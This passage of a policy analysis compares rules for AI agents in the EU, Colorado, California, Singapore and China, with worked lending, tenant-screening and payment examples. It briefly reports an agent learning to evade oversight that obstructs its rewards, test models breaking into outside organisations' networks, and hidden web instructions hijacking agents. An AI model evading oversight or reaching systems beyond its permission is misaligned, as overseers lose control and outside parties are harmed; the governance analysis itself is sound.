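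An agent's behaviour can also drift while its purpose stays the same. If the lending agent has a lasting memory, it might learn from loan officers' corrections that applications from one district tend to fail, and start refusing them. The Act accepts changes that the provider planned for and assessed at the start. An unplanned change that affects compliance can be a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If they are right, a provider would have to limit what the agent remembers, or record and test each change, losing some of the adaptability that made the agent attractive.

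### Can anyone oversee an agent while it works?

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for unexpected behaviour, remain aware of automation bias, and interpret the output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control.

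The bank may let the agent decide alone while someone watches, provided that the oversight matches the risk and the agent's autonomy, so a human need not be in the loop for each decision. Separately, EU data protection law restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. Where it allows them in lending, applicants can generally demand that a person review the case.

Gardhouse and colleagues object that Article 14 assumes a kind of control over agents that people rarely have. An overseer would have to understand the agent's actions as they happen, and someone would have to be able to stop or undo them. But agents can act faster than people can read, may hand work to other agents, and often reveal little about how they reached a decision. An automatic shutdown works only if its designers foresaw the event that should trigger it, and actions can be reversed only if there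 is a safe earlier state to return to.

Live review quickly becomes impractical for the lending agent. At thirty steps per application, the agent takes 60,000 actions a day. Even if people reviewed only the final decisions and spent ten minutes on each, the bank would need about 42 full-time reviewers. That would cancel much of the saving, and human reviewers often miss errors anyway. The bank can also only partly reverse the agent's actions. It can reopen a refusal, but by then the applicant may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, and the bank may never recover money that the agent paid to a fraudster.

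Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that, although the provider has to design and describe oversight measures, no clear rule obliges the bank, as deployer, to put them into practice. This seems too pessimistic, because the instructions for use must describe the measures and Article 26 obliges the bank to follow those instructions. An authority could reasonably treat a bank that ignored them as in breach, though it would have little to enforce if an instruction were as vague as "monitor regularly".

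Developers train many agents by rewarding good results, and Nannini and colleagues also warn that such an agent may learn to evade oversight that gets in the way of those results. They therefore want limits on an agent's access to be enforced outside the model. If the bank's payment system rejects any transfer above €5,000, the limit holds whatever the agent has learned, but the agent might not obey an instruction not to exceed €5,000.

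Such limits are part of a broader reply to the objection. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that people can exercise much of their oversight before the agent acts. The person in charge sets the rules, limits and values the agent works within, and the conditions under which it must stop and ask. Afterwards the person inspects the logs and the agent's reasons, and revises the rules. Baum and colleagues compare this with a manager who sets a subordinate's goals and limits and reviews the results later. But a human subordinate already understands a good deal about the firm's values, and the manager can check that understanding in conversation. An agent may lack that background, so the person in charge has to write much more down.

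For the lending agent, the bank might cap loans at €5,000, have a person review every refusal of a vulnerable customer, forbid new sources of data, and pause the agent if its refusal rate moves by more than two percentage points in a week. If these rules sent 5% of applications, or 100 a day, to staff, reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 17 hours a day, which is the work of two full-time reviewers.

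Baum and colleagues present this as an addition to live intervention, and Article 14 supports them. It requires oversight while the system is in use, so a bank could not set limits and then leave the agent unsupervised for months. Their argument is philosophical, and they have not tested it on working agents. They also acknowledge that rules set in advance can create an illusion of control. A rule against lending to people with unstable incomes may seem prudent but still exclude seasonal workers who always repay. Limits also protect best against harms that someone anticipated.

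The objection is therefore strong against readings of Article 14 that rely on a person following each action, but weaker against the article as a whole, which leaves room for limits and referrals. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg likewise want oversight to move to the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates agents and their tools. Much will depend on the technical standard for human oversight, one of the late standards that led to the postponement.

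### The postponement

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. Disagreement over Annex I products held up a deal in April 2026, but Parliament and the member states approved the law in June, and it took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The law postpones the high-risk duties for Annex III uses by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I products by a year, to 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted the start dates to depend on when the standards were ready, with these dates as the latest possible. Lawmakers preferred fixed dates, so the rules will start even if the standards are late again.

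The omnibus did not postpone the chapter containing the reporting and monitoring duties in Articles 72 and 73. But these duties cover only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, does not apply until the new dates. In practice, the duties presumably will not take effect until then either.

The European Parliament and Council say they postponed the rules because standards and guidance were late and member states had been slow to set up national authorities. They conclude that keeping the old date would have raised costs without justification. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the law. Without them, the provider of the lending agent has to guess what "an appropriate level of accuracy" means and may have to rebuild its tests later. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer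 Mistral, had asked in an open letter for a two-year pause, complaining of unclear and overlapping rules.

The lack of finished standards partly justifies the delay. European standards bodies were aiming to finish by the end of 2026, after the original date, and guessing wrong about the requirements would hurt small providers most. But the standards will leave much undecided. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, they describe how to measure accuracy but not how accurate a system must be. Gardhouse and colleagues also note that most members of the committee writing the standards come from industry, so most of the drafters come from the same sector as the companies that gained from the delay. That is awkward, but slow agreement among many parties is enough to explain the lateness without deliberate stalling.

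Critics of the omnibus argue that the delay leaves people with less protection. In November 2025, more than 120 civil society groups and trade unions opposed the wider package of digital reforms, calling it a historic rollback of digital rights. In January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities voiced concern about how postponing the high-risk rules would affect fundamental rights. If the lending agent refuses an applicant in early 2027, she cannot use the Act to demand an explanation. She still has rights under data protection, consumer credit and discrimination law, but the Act will not yet have required the bank to carry out the impact assessment that might have prevented an unfair refusal.

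The delay also means that authorities will learn less from the spread of agents than they could have, because they will not receive incident reports under Article 73. Unlike a staged release, which limits access to the agent, the omnibus postpones the rules while agents continue to spread. Regulatory sandboxes could fill part of the gap, but the omnibus gives member states until August 2027 to open them.

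One exemption may matter more for agents than the dates. If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the new start date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. The exemption also covers further copies of the same type and model. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) A provider therefore has a reason to launch its lending agent in November 2027 rather than January 2028. The exemption makes sense for a lift, whose design may stay the same for years, but an agent's provider may replace the underlying model every few months. The omnibus doesn't specify whether that counts as a significant change. If it does, most agents will soon lose the exemption, and if it doesn't, they could change almost completely and remain exempt.

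The omnibus also made smaller changes. It replaced the duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a duty to take measures that support their understanding. Functions that serve only convenience or efficiency no longer count as safety components, unless their failure would endanger people. The omnibus also added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, in a list of codes that show which technologies an outside assessor is competent to examine. No outside assessor would examine the lending agent, because its provider does the assessment.

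### Who pays for the harm

The AI Act provides for fines but gives injured people no right to compensation. In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make it easier to sue. It would have let courts order a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system and, in some cases, presume that the company's fault caused the AI's harmful output unless the company proved otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

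The new Product Liability Directive remains in place, and member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products that reach the market after that date and treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. Manufacturers also remain responsible for defects caused by their own later updates, which is important for agents.

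The directive would help a patient who had a stroke after an agent renewed the wrong tablets, but not the refused borrower. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. The borrower would have to sue under national law, where she may need to prove that the bank or the software company was at fault. To do so, she would need to know what happened inside a system she has never seen, a burden the withdrawn directive would have eased. The gap in protection is therefore widest for decisions about money and work, where the harm is a lost opportunity rather than an injury.

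### Models that were still under test

In 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI models had got into the computer systems of outside organisations during testing. The disclosures led to a dispute over whether the AI Act applies to a model before its release.

A product-safety law normally begins to apply when a company puts a product on the market. *Frequently Asked Questions*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists research, testing and development before that point as exempt from the Act. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. A laboratory test that unintentionally reaches someone else's network does not fit that definition well.

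The Commission relies instead on the rules for the most capable general-purpose models, which the omnibus did not postpone. In a statement quoted in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), it argued that developers must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of a model's main training run until its retirement. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

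Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how these powers apply to unreleased models. The remedies seem harder to apply to such models than the duties, because a developer can assess risks at any stage but an authority cannot recall a model that has never been on sale. The Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report that the Act required about one of the incidents. This implies that the Commission thinks the Act covers at least some of them, though no court has yet ruled on the question.

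Gori sees a similar problem in liability law, because a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. He asks whether it should be enough for a developer to say it did not want the incident to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the AI Office has the powers it needs but lacks the political backing, money and technical expertise to use them quickly. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, doubts that withdrawing a model achieves much when the developer can say it has already moved on to another. He wants regulators to specify what a developer must do to prevent the next incident, which could include cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the safety problem.

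## Colorado's AI law, before and after its replacement

Colorado postponed its AI law and then replaced it before it applied, whereas the European Union postponed its rules for high-risk systems but kept them. Colorado's two acts cover nearly the same decisions, but the 2024 act would have required companies to look for discrimination in advance, while the 2026 act mainly gives people rights after a decision has gone against them.

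### The act that never took effect

Governor Jared Polis signed SB 24-205 on 17 May 2024. Byte Back (2026), a blog by privacy lawyers, calls it the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States. It covered AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in one. It required developers (the act's word for providers) and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or impact based on characteristics such as race, age or disability.

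"Reasonable care" is a vague standard, so the act gave companies a clearer way to show they had met it. According to Plural Policy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law would presume that a developer had used reasonable care if it met specific duties, though the state could still try to prove otherwise. The act treated deployers similarly. A large landlord that screened tenants with AI, for example, would have had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact every year, tell applicants about the system, and offer reasons and an appeal to those it turned down.

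Polis signed the act with doubts. In a letter quoted by Health Law Advisor, he said Colorado was "among the first in the country" to try to regulate the AI industry on such a scale. He worried about the act's impact on the industry, preferred a single federal approach, and urged legislators to revise the act before it took effect.

In August 2025 a special session delayed the start of Colorado's 2024 AI act from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to an update to *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law* (Werner, 2024). In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the act in court. On 14 May, less than seven weeks before the act would have taken effect, Governor Polis signed its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*. Because the 2024 duties never took effect, nobody knows from experience whether they would have reduced discrimination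 or what they would have cost.

| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI; deployers with under 50 staff could escape some duties | Developers and deployers of any size, with separate treatment for most insurers and health providers |
| Which decisions | Education, jobs, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance, legal services | Much the same, but without legal services |
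| What triggers a duty | The AI makes the decision or is a "substantial factor" in it | The technology's output "materially influences" the decision |
| Assessment | Risk management programme and yearly impact assessment | None; developers must document uses, training data and known limits |
| Notice | Before the decision | Before the decision; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation | Main reasons for an adverse decision | Within 30 days, the decision and the technology's role in it |
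| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only; deployers had to report discrimination they found | Attorney general only; 60 days to fix most violations, a provision that expires in 2030 |
| Start date | 1 February 2026, then 30 June 2026; never applied | 1 January 2027 |

The law firm Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act* lists the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the duty of reasonable care among the most controversial parts of the old act. Legislators dropped all of them. Discrimination is still illegal under other laws. If a tenant wins a discrimination case, the court divides the fault between the developer and the landlord, and neither can use a contract to pass liability for its own conduct to the other. But the tenant has to suspect discrimination before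 she can sue, and her own score won't reveal a gap between groups. The yearly impact assessment would have given the landlord a reason to look for that gap.

The new act is wider in one respect. The old one covered systems that infer how to produce an output, while the new one covers almost any technology that processes personal data and computes something used in a decision about a person. A fixed formula like Robodebt's would probably count, although calculators and some spreadsheets are exempt.

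### An agent that chooses tenants

To "materially influence" a decision, an output must be a non-trivial factor in it and affect the outcome, for instance by scoring people or narrowing the options. The old test was easier to meet. According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, the AI only had to assist with the decision and be capable of altering it.

Suppose a property manager in Denver has 20 flats to let and 400 applicants. Her AI agent fetches each applicant's credit report and rental history and computes a score from 0 to 100. It rejects everyone who scores below 60, ranks the rest and books viewings for the top 60 applicants, all without a person reading the files.

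The act clearly covers the rejections, since the lease of a home is on its list and the score alone determines who is rejected. The bookings are less clear, because the act exempts routine scheduling that doesn't materially influence who gets access. An agent that offered viewings to all 400 applicants in the order they applied would probably be exempt. This agent uses its ranking to decide who sees a flat, and people who aren't allowed to view a flat rarely get the lease. Even an agent that offered everyone a viewing could fall under the act if it gave low scorers slots at the end of the month, after the flats had been let.

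It is harder to tell whether the act covers the score if the manager reads the 60 remaining files and picks the tenants herself. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), issued in August, offers two possible standards. Under Standard 1, the score falls outside the act only if its effect was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under Standard 2, it may fall outside the act if other information played a significantly larger part. Both standards presume that the score influenced the manager's decision if it was about the applicant, her decision matched it, and she either saw it or saw only what it had filtered.

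Under Standard 2 she could rebut that presumption by showing that she had independently reviewed substantial other information, that it supported her choice, and that she had the authority and knowledge to make it. This might take her choice among the 60 finalists outside the act, but it would not change how the act applies to the 340 people whose files she never opened, who most need an explanation.

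Standard 2 also depends heavily on the manager's own account of what persuaded her. Because of automation bias, she may not know how much a score of 91 influenced her reading of a file. A judgment she recorded before she could see the score would be better evidence, and the department listed this under Standard 1.

Coverage depends mostly on how the landlord uses the software. A landlord that gradually lets a general-purpose office AI agent start picking tenants becomes a deployer. As in Europe, the landlord may get little help with its duties, because the developer must provide documentation only for agents it marketed, configured or sold for such decisions.

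### Reasons and review

The Colorado Department of Law's draft *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026) set out what a refused applicant should receive. A landlord must give the applicant the main reasons for the refusal, and "internal standards" would be too vague. If one of the reasons was a score, the landlord must disclose the score and the personal data behind it. The applicant can follow a link to find the name of each source of that data.

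Under the draft rules, a landlord must be able to explain accurately why the software influenced the decision. This may be the hardest requirement for an agent built on a language model to meet, because the reasons the model generates for a score may not be what produced it. A simple points system would be much easier to defend, even if it predicted missed rent slightly less well.

The applicant can correct wrong facts, but not the score itself, and can ask for human review. The kind of review required depends on what went wrong. In one of the draft's examples, a landlord declines to renew a lease after software predicts that the tenant won't pay. The tenant's record lists violations but omits that an investigation cleared the tenant of some of them. Running the software again would repeat the error, so a trained reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence without using automated decision-making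 technology. But when a shop refuses someone a credit card because of a low credit score, the reviewer only needs to check that the software worked as intended.

The draft presumes that review is commercially reasonable when the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, and the example treats the lost lease as such a harm. It is less clear whether being refused one flat among many would qualify.

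Timing may matter more than the standard of review. The landlord has 30 days to send the explanation and 45 days to complete a review, so an applicant could wait 75 days even if she requests the review immediately, and by then someone else would be living in the flat. The draft would suspend the refusal during the review "where possible", which is realistic for a tenant who is already in her home. For a new letting, few would consider it possible, because keeping an $1,800-a-month flat empty for 45 days would cost the landlord $2,700 in rent. A new applicant would therefore benefit mainly from being able to correct the record before she applies elsewhere.

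### The dispute over the rules

In Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, Senator Robert Rodriguez, a sponsor of the bill, argued that someone refused housing or a job by automated technology deserves to know the criteria and have a chance to correct mistakes. In October, the privacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay pressed the attorney general for stronger rules.

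Business groups wanted the act to cover less. CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, asked for a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the act as long as a person keeps full authority over the decision, even if that person consults the tool's output. This would make the act easy to avoid, because a manager can have full authority and still approve whatever the agent recommends.

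An interim draft of 6 October adopted Standard 2 but kept the presumption. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, raised a stronger objection to the presumption in its submission, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, where Crenshaw (2026) says it confuses correlation with causation. If a careful manager and a good agent agree about 90% of applicants, the presumption applies to that 90% even if she ignored the agent. That is true, but the manager can rebut the presumption with records that only she has. Without it, the applicant would have to prove what the manager was thinking.

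Crenshaw also wants landlords to disclose categories of data sources, such as "public records", because tracing each broker's own suppliers may be impossible. The draft's requirement seems demanding for a small landlord. But an applicant can't learn from a category whom to contact about a false eviction record, and the next landlord may buy the same record. As a fallback, Crenshaw proposes naming the company that supplied the data directly, which would at least give the applicant a company to contact first.

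The Chamber also asks that the act exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, which would again leave a formula like Robodebt's outside the act.

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also objected at the end of October to the short time for implementation and to possible conflicts with existing laws. The Chamber asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of any duties under them. The attorney general's office said only that it would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted.

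The department could hardly do much more with its funding. The act gives it $46,190 for the 2026–27 financial year, on the assumption that it needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. Because individuals can't sue under the act, enforcement of the new rights depends mostly on that part-time position, at least in the first months.

Crenshaw complains that the department published no quantitative estimate of what compliance would cost businesses. A rough calculation suggests that human review need not be the expensive part. If a company refuses 6,000 of 10,000 rental applications a year, and 5% of the refused applicants request a two-hour review, the reviews take 600 hours. At $50 an hour, that is $30,000, or $3 for each of the 10,000 applications. If 30% requested a review, the cost would rise to $18 per application. The calculation excludes legal advice, new software and tracing data, which could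 easily cost more in the first year.

### California's rules

California's privacy regulator took a different route, through regulations under the state's existing privacy law. Its duties for automated decisions also start on 1 January 2027, and they cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care. (A separate California law deals with insurers' medical decisions.)

California's threshold is much higher than Colorado's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that the technology must substantially replace human decision-making, meaning that the business makes the decision without human involvement. Human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The Denver agent would be covered in California as long as nobody read the files. If staff spent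 ten minutes on each of the 400 applications, about 67 hours in all, the landlord could escape the rules on automated decisions. California's privacy law also exempts many smaller businesses, while Colorado's act applies to companies of any size.

Businesses above the threshold have heavier duties than in Colorado. They must carry out a risk assessment that weighs the technology's benefits against its harms, including discrimination, which is similar to what Colorado dropped. They must also tell people in advance how the system works, and either let them opt out or offer an appeal to someone who can overturn the decision. An opt-out could help a rental applicant more than a review 75 days later, because the applicant can use it before the flat is let to someone else. But the landlord may choose to offer the appeal instead, and an applicant who opts out could still lose the flat if the alternative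 process is slower.

California's regulator estimated in 2024 that an early draft of its rules, which also included cybersecurity audits, would directly cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. It later narrowed the rules considerably, so the figure is a poor guide to the cost of the final version and an even poorer guide to the cost of Colorado's law.

### Pressure from Washington

Federal pre-emption would let national law override state rules like these. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He singled out Colorado's 2024 act in the order, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination might force AI models to produce false results.

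An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself; that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In late November 2026, Zweifel-Keegan was still telling companies to prepare for both states' rules to start on 1 January. The replacement act may also be harder to challenge, since it omits the duty criticised in the order. A company could still argue that the required explanations violate its freedom of speech or reveal trade secrets, though the act lets companies withhold trade secrets.

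The xAI lawsuit leaves some doubt about enforcement. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that the case was continuing and enforcement was suspended, even though the act xAI had challenged was about to be replaced. Davis Polk says the new act takes effect in January only if the attorney general has finished the rules by then. The act itself contains no such condition, although it requires him to adopt the rules by that date.

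Federal agencies can also act against AI companies under existing laws. In October 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

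This kind of enforcement requires neither a new definition of an agent nor a two-year wait for a start date. But an investigation covers what a company has already done, and other companies learn little from it about what to do until the agency brings or settles a case. This enforcement also gives a refused tenant no right to an explanation. For that she would have to rely on state law or the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act, which already requires a landlord to notify her if a credit or background report contributed to the refusal.

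## Singapore's and China's rules written for agents

The laws in Europe and Colorado cover agents only as one kind of AI. In 2026 Singapore and China each published a document specifically about agents. Singapore's is a manual for companies on how to limit, test and supervise agents. China's is a plan for ministries, local governments and industry to both promote and control them. Neither document contains penalties or by itself requires companies to get permission before deploying an agent.

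### How Singapore's framework limits an agent

Josephine Teo, Singapore's minister for digital development and information, launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* at the World Economic Forum on 22 January 2026. The framework comes from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates media and telecoms and promotes the digital economy. Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do (Conventus Law, *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*).

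Under the framework, companies should limit an agent's risks beforehand, make people accountable for it, apply technical controls, and help users take responsibility.

IMDA assesses risk by how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. Limits on tools and data mostly reduce the harm. An agent that can only read a customer database may leak it but can't overwrite it. Blocking the agent's access to the open web also makes failure less likely, because a web page can contain hidden instructions that hijack the agent. Limiting the agent's freedom does too, since an agent that follows a written procedure is more predictable than one that chooses its own steps. If one limit halves the chance of a failure and another halves the loss, the expected loss falls by three quarters. But a tightly limited agent hands more unusual cases back to staff, so it saves them less time.

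Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person or department, so that the company can trace who is responsible for the agent's actions. Generally, nobody should be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. IMDA admits that current identity systems work poorly when an agent acts for several people with different permissions, or creates other agents to help it.

Within the company, leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams test and monitor them, and security teams look for weaknesses. The company should use contracts with outside parties to settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. The EU's AI Act sets much of that division by law. A small firm in Singapore that buys an agent from a large AI developer may have to accept the developer's standard terms, in which case IMDA advises it to reconsider the deployment or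 restrict what the agent can access.

IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, because it considers continuous oversight of every workflow impractical at scale. It lists four occasions for a checkpoint:

- high-stakes decisions, such as final decisions in health care
- irreversible actions, such as deleting data or making a payment
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
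- limits that users set for themselves, such as purchases above a certain price

### A payment agent under the framework

Suppose a wholesaler in Singapore wants an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent would read 100 invoices a day, check each one against the purchase order and delivery note, and send the money. Following IMDA's advice, the wholesaler would let the agent read orders and deliveries but not change a supplier's bank details, because fraudsters often send convincing invoices with new account numbers. If the clerk responsible for the agent needs a manager's approval to pay more than S$5,000, the agent would need it too.

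The framework is less clear about which payments need approval. It lists payments in general among the irreversible actions, but also gives the example of an agent that needs approval only for payments above a set amount. At five minutes each, approving all 100 daily payments would take more than eight hours, and the agent would save little time. If eight invoices exceed S$5,000 and another four look unusual, approving only those 12 would take an hour.

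But a limit per payment does not cap the total loss. If a fraudster learned to send invoices for just under S$5,000, the other 88 payments could add up to nearly S$440,000 a day. If those payments normally average S$600 each, or S$52,800 a day in total, the wholesaler could stop the agent once that day's unapproved payments reach S$60,000. IMDA's advice on monitoring supports this kind of control. It suggests alerts for repeated tool calls and unusual patterns, with the most serious alerts halting the agent until a person has looked.

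The clerk may still approve the 12 requests without reading them. IMDA recognises automation bias and alert fatigue, in which people stop responding to warnings because they see so many. It recommends short, clear requests instead of long logs, training in how agents typically fail, and regular audits of whether human oversight works. It does not explain how to run these audits. A company could plant false invoices among the real requests and count how many the clerk catches. If she caught 12 out of 20 in a month, her true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, so a small company would need several months to tell whether its checkpoint works.

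Before launch, the wholesaler should test the whole process, including whether the agent calls the right tools in the right order and asks for approval when it should. IMDA recommends testing repeatedly on varied data in a realistic setting, while taking care not to give the agent access to real systems too early. By the rule of three, even after 3,000 test payments without an error, the error rate could still be high enough to cause a wrong payment every ten days. This is one reason IMDA also recommends a gradual rollout, starting with experienced users, trusted tools or lower-risk systems. The wholesaler might begin with a few suppliers it has known for years.

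The framework's last part concerns the people who use the agent or deal with it. Staff should know what it can do and how it fails. Suppliers who write to the agent should know that it isn't a person and have a human to contact if something goes wrong. IMDA also warns that staff may lose basic skills as agents take over entry-level work. A clerk who has never matched an invoice to a delivery note will have trouble judging the 12 that reach her.

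Some risk will remain, and IMDA lets the company decide whether it is tolerable. This is reasonable for the wholesaler, which loses its own money if the agent pays a fraudster. It is much less reasonable for a clinic whose agent renews prescriptions, because the patient would suffer most of the harm and has no say in how much risk is acceptable. The framework recommends that companies provide a contact for people unhappy with an agent's decision, but it gives those people no right to a review and sets no deadline for one.

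### New versions and case studies

IMDA published version 1.5 of the framework on 20 May 2026. According to MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026), it incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies and adds case studies involving PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google, among others. Baker McKenzie (2026) says the new version covers multi-agent systems, agents bought from other companies, and automation bias, among other subjects.

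The addition on multi-agent systems matters because checks on a single agent can miss errors that begin elsewhere. In an example from the first version, one agent invents a stock figure, which leads other agents to order too much. If the wholesaler used such agents, the supplier would deliver the goods and send a genuine invoice. The order, delivery note and invoice would all match, so the payment agent would correctly pay for the excess goods.

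Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* explains that the case studies show other companies how to apply the advice. They are weaker evidence that the advice prevents harm, because IMDA asked specifically for examples of good practice, and a company whose agent had caused harm would have little reason to volunteer. A better test would compare incidents at firms that follow the framework with those at similar firms that don't.

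In October IMDA added a starter kit for testing agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that the kit followed accounts of agents acting in unintended ways. IMDA also announced an accreditation scheme for AI testing firms, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). Accreditation could make voluntary guidance more effective, but only if customers who can't inspect an agent themselves insist on a report from an accredited tester.

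### What China's opinions cover

On 8 May 2026, China's Cyberspace Administration, National Development and Reform Commission (the planning ministry) and Ministry of Industry and Information Technology jointly issued their Implementation Opinions on agents. HKU's *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) calls the Chinese approach top-down and Singapore's bottom-up.

The opinions define agents as systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, according to the full translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*. IMDA concentrates on agents built on language models, while the Chinese document also covers "embodied" agents such as cleaning and rescue robots.

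China's rules sort agents by where they work and how much harm they could do. For sensitive sectors and key industries, the Cyberspace Administration and the sector's own regulator are to decide which uses to allow, and to apply filing, testing and product recalls. Filing means a company submits details of its product to the authorities. China already requires this for many public chatbots, and it works much like a licence because officials examine a chatbot before they accept the filing. For low-risk uses such as entertainment and routine office work, the authorities would rely on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation.

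An agent that renews prescriptions would presumably count as sensitive, and one that summarises a hospital's meetings would not. But the opinions don't list the sensitive sectors or set a date for deciding which uses to allow. The translations also leave it unclear whether a hospital may use an agent before officials have decided. In Geopolitechs's translation, the authorities determine "permissible application scenarios", while in Coinlive's they determine "open scenarios".

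The opinions also distinguish decisions that only the user may make, decisions that need the user's authorisation, and decisions an agent may make alone. Users keep the right to know about the agent's own decisions and to have the final say over them. This works well for someone whose phone assistant books a train. But when a bank uses an agent to refuse a loan, the user is arguably the bank, so the right to a final say does not help the applicant. The applicant is protected instead by the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021. When an automated decision significantly affects someone, the law lets them demand an explanation and reject the decision if it was made by automation alone.

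The standards programme is the most concrete part. The authorities plan standards for security, testing and the ways agents connect to software and to each other, and they support mandatory standards in health care, transport, media and public security. Finance and energy are not on that list. In June, China issued its first national standard for connecting agents, which gives them digital identities (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). A shared identity system could help investigators trace which company's agent sent a false order. It would also make agents easier to deploy widely, and Cao says the standard's aims include cutting costs and encouraging companies to adopt agents.

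Much of the document promotes adoption. It names 19 areas of use, including power dispatching, credit approval, diagnosis, government approvals and court work, many of which it would presumably treat as sensitive. An official quoted in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) linked the opinions to a national target of more than 70% adoption of agents and smart devices by 2027. He did not specify whether the figure refers to people, companies or devices. The target comes from the State Council's "AI+" policy of August 2025, which encourages AI in almost every industry.

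| Part of the opinions | What the authorities intend | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| User control | Users have the final say, and agents stay within what users authorised | Policy goal, though data protection law gives some related rights |
| Sensitive sectors | Officials choose the permitted uses and apply filing, testing and recalls | Binding only where another law or regulation provides for it |
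| Everyday and office uses | Self-assessment, reporting, platform rules | Mostly voluntary, apart from existing law and platforms' contracts |
| Technical standards | National and industry standards, some of them mandatory | Mandatory standards bind once issued; recommended ones do not |
| Registration of agents | A platform for identities and declared abilities | A plan to explore |
| Credit ratings for companies | Industry bodies rate firms for abuses such as false advertising | Joining is voluntary; punishment needs a basis in law |
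| Adoption | 19 areas of use and the 70% target | Policy goal |

### What happens to a firm that ignores them

Singapore does not penalize companies merely for ignoring the framework. But if a company's agent leaks customers' data, the company could be fined under the Personal Data Protection Act up to S$1 million or 10% of its turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. Customers can also sue for breach of contract or negligence, and a court might treat the framework as evidence of what a careful company would do. That gives the voluntary guidance some indirect force, but much of IMDA's advice is about what companies should "consider", and it is hard to prove that a company failed to consider something.

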